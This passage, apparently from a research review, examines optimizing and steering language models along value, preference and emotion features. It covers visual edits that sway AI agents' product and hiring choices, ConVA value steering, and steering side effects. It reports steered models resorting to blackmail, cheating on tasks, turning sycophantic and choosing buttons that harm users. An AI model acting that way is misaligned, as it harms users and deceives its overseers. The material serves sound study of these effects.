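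The rule made the text sensible, but the models' rankings still were not. The Center for AI Safety reports that models preferred scenes such as a cozy afternoon to curing cancer, and judged the dysphoric inputs to be worse than a large-scale nuclear war. The wording of the comparison may explain some of this, since a person asked which of two experiences would be more pleasant might also pick a warm afternoon over reading a sentence about cancer research. But in contrived scenarios, models also chose the euphoric text over saving a human life, which the wording explains less well.

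A language prior can't correct this kind of error, since a cozy afternoon and a cure for cancer are both ordinary things to write about. The images were unnatural inputs and were ranked strangely, and the text search fixed only the first problem. Ren's team at the Center for AI Safety warns that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes people want.

They also advise caution about the reverse search, because nobody knows whether the models' states matter morally. According to the commentary, they compensated models that had seen dysphoric inputs by giving them extra euphoric ones afterward.

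### Realistic edits that change choices

A search limited to realistic images can still change what a model chooses. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied four choices that people might delegate to an AI agent: which product to buy, which house or hotel to look at, and which job candidate to pick. The study sampled 100 images for each task and let an image-editing model change the lighting, background, framing or props, as long as the product, building or person remained recognizable as the same one. Without that rule, the search could have succeeded by swapping in a better product.

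The search adjusted the instructions given to the editor rather than the pixels. In the team's own version of the method, three AI judges compare two edits of the same picture. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and its vote counts only if it picks the same image both times. A language model then uses the judges' comments to rewrite the instructions behind the losing edit, and the process repeats until the votes are nearly even. Searching through an editor restricts the results in the same way as searching through a generator's codes.

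Cherep and colleagues used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge in every search and tested nine models on the edited pictures. The edits significantly shifted the models' choices, and they also shifted people's choices in an online experiment with 154 participants. The euphoric images, by contrast, barely affected any model except the one they targeted. Visible edits evidently appeal to preferences that many models share with one another and with people.

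The shared preference still leads to bad decisions. Someone who asks an agent to find a hotel wants the better hotel, but these edits improved only the photograph. A penalty on unnatural images would not catch this problem, just as it would not catch the preference for happy faces in image scorers. Making the backgrounds and lighting of competing pictures more alike before the model chose reduced the effect but did not remove it.

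### Adding a value direction to a model's activity

All these searches work through inputs, but steering needs no picture or text that excites the feature.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, steered models toward ten basic human values with a method called ConVA. They controlled for context when finding each value's direction, so that it would represent the value rather than the settings in which people usually discuss it. The probes for "horse" showed that a direction can otherwise represent the meadow instead of the animal. ConVA then uses a gate to change the model's activations only as much as needed to control the value. They report the highest success rate among the methods they compared, with no loss of ability or fluency, even when the prompt pushed toward the opposite value.

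The smallest sufficient change is easy to calculate for a linear probe. If the probe's reading is $w \cdot h + b$ and the target reading is $t$, the smallest change to the activity $h$ that reaches the target is

$$\Delta h = \frac{t - (w \cdot h + b)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Suppose $w = (2, 1)$, the current reading is −1 and the target is 2. The reading must rise by 3 and $\|w\|^2 = 5$, so the change is $\frac{3}{5}w$, or (1.2, 0.6). This kind of method stops once the reading reaches the target, whereas activation maximization keeps increasing it. ConVA's good results are therefore evidence only about mild optimization of a value feature.

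Strong steering eventually ruins a model's text, and simple geometry gives one reason. Suppose the activity has length 10, and the direction being added has length one and is unrelated to it. Many language models rescale their activity to a standard length before each further computation. After rescaling, the original activity keeps the following share of its former size:

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Share of the original activity that remains |
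|---|---|
| 3 | 96% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 32% |
| 100 | 10% |

At high steering strengths, the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the prompt was, so the output can no longer fit the prompt. The strength at which this happens depends on the norm of the activations, so a strength that is mild in one model or layer may be destructive in another. Some directions do damage at lower strengths than the norm suggests, because later layers may respond strongly to small changes along them.

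### What steering a good-sounding feature does

Steering a model with a correctly labeled direction can still produce unwelcome behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion directions that predicted its preferences. According to Williams's summary, strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to resort to blackmail and to cheat on tasks, while strengthening the "loving" direction made it more sycophantic. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect did not simply depend on whether the emotion was pleasant.

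The same directions represent the emotions of the model's own character, the user and people in stories. In a search for text that activates the "joy" direction, a story about a joyful stranger might therefore score as high as any text that pleased the user.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a direction in a language model's activity that seems to track how well things are going for the model, relative to its goals. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to walk through a text maze where some tiles earned a reward and others a penalty, then found the direction by comparing the model's activity on paths that ended on each kind of tile. The direction also tracked success on unrelated tasks such as math problems, and steering along it also changed the behavior of a copy that had never seen the maze. Steering toward failure made the model refuse more requests and doubt its answers, sometimes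 in loops that began "Wait — no, that's not right" and never settled on an answer. Steering toward success made it more compliant and confident.

These results show a basic weakness of steering as a way to maximize value. If a direction represents the model's estimate of how well things are going, adding to it raises the estimate without improving anything else. For example, raising the model's confidence in a math answer doesn't make the answer more correct. A search over inputs has to find an input that raises the estimate, and that input might actually be good.

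The preference direction studied by Gilg and colleagues is closer to the proposals for using value features. They derived it from models' choices between tasks, and steering along it could make a model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. This worked in Google's Gemma-3-27B but had no effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged. Williams concludes that the direction is at most part of the mechanism that produces the choices, so maximizing it would leave out the rest.

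Steering can also change one measure of a model's state without changing another, even when the two moved together under euphoric images. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment that added a "pain" direction to a model and offered buttons that would supposedly relieve the pain while harming the user. The model never pressed a harmful button in the comparison runs with no real steering. In one set of 1,212 steered trials, it made a harmful choice in 373 but never mentioned pain when asked about its state. The model may not have been choosing relief, since choices did not track relief in later versions of the experiment that inspired this one. A change in a model's choices is therefore weak evidence about its state unless other measures agree, and Ren and colleagues were right to check several.

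### Training a model to excite a value feature

Training offers a third route. Goodfire took it to reduce false statements, which people can check against the facts.

*The Poison Is the Medicine*, a community blog post, describes something closer to value features, though in the harmful direction. It reports training a tiny model to generate prompts that pushed other models along internal directions for anxiety, fragmentation and helplessness. A model with 4 billion parameters was then trained on about 200 examples of calm responses to such prompts, and it also produced less harmful output after this training. The post is thin evidence, but its first step has the same structure as Goodfire's, since one model learns to write text that activates a feature in another. The second step used examples rather than a reward for activating a feature, so the improvement isn't evidence about the effects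 of maximizing one.

None of the experiments in this section maximized a model's representation of human values and then asked people whether the result was good. Ren and colleagues maximized the models' own preferences and judged the results by the models' choices, ratings and writing. Jin and colleagues worked with human values but looked for the smallest sufficient change. The experiments also dealt with single pictures, short texts and individual answers, whereas the alignment proposals would require optimizing a long plan against a value feature.
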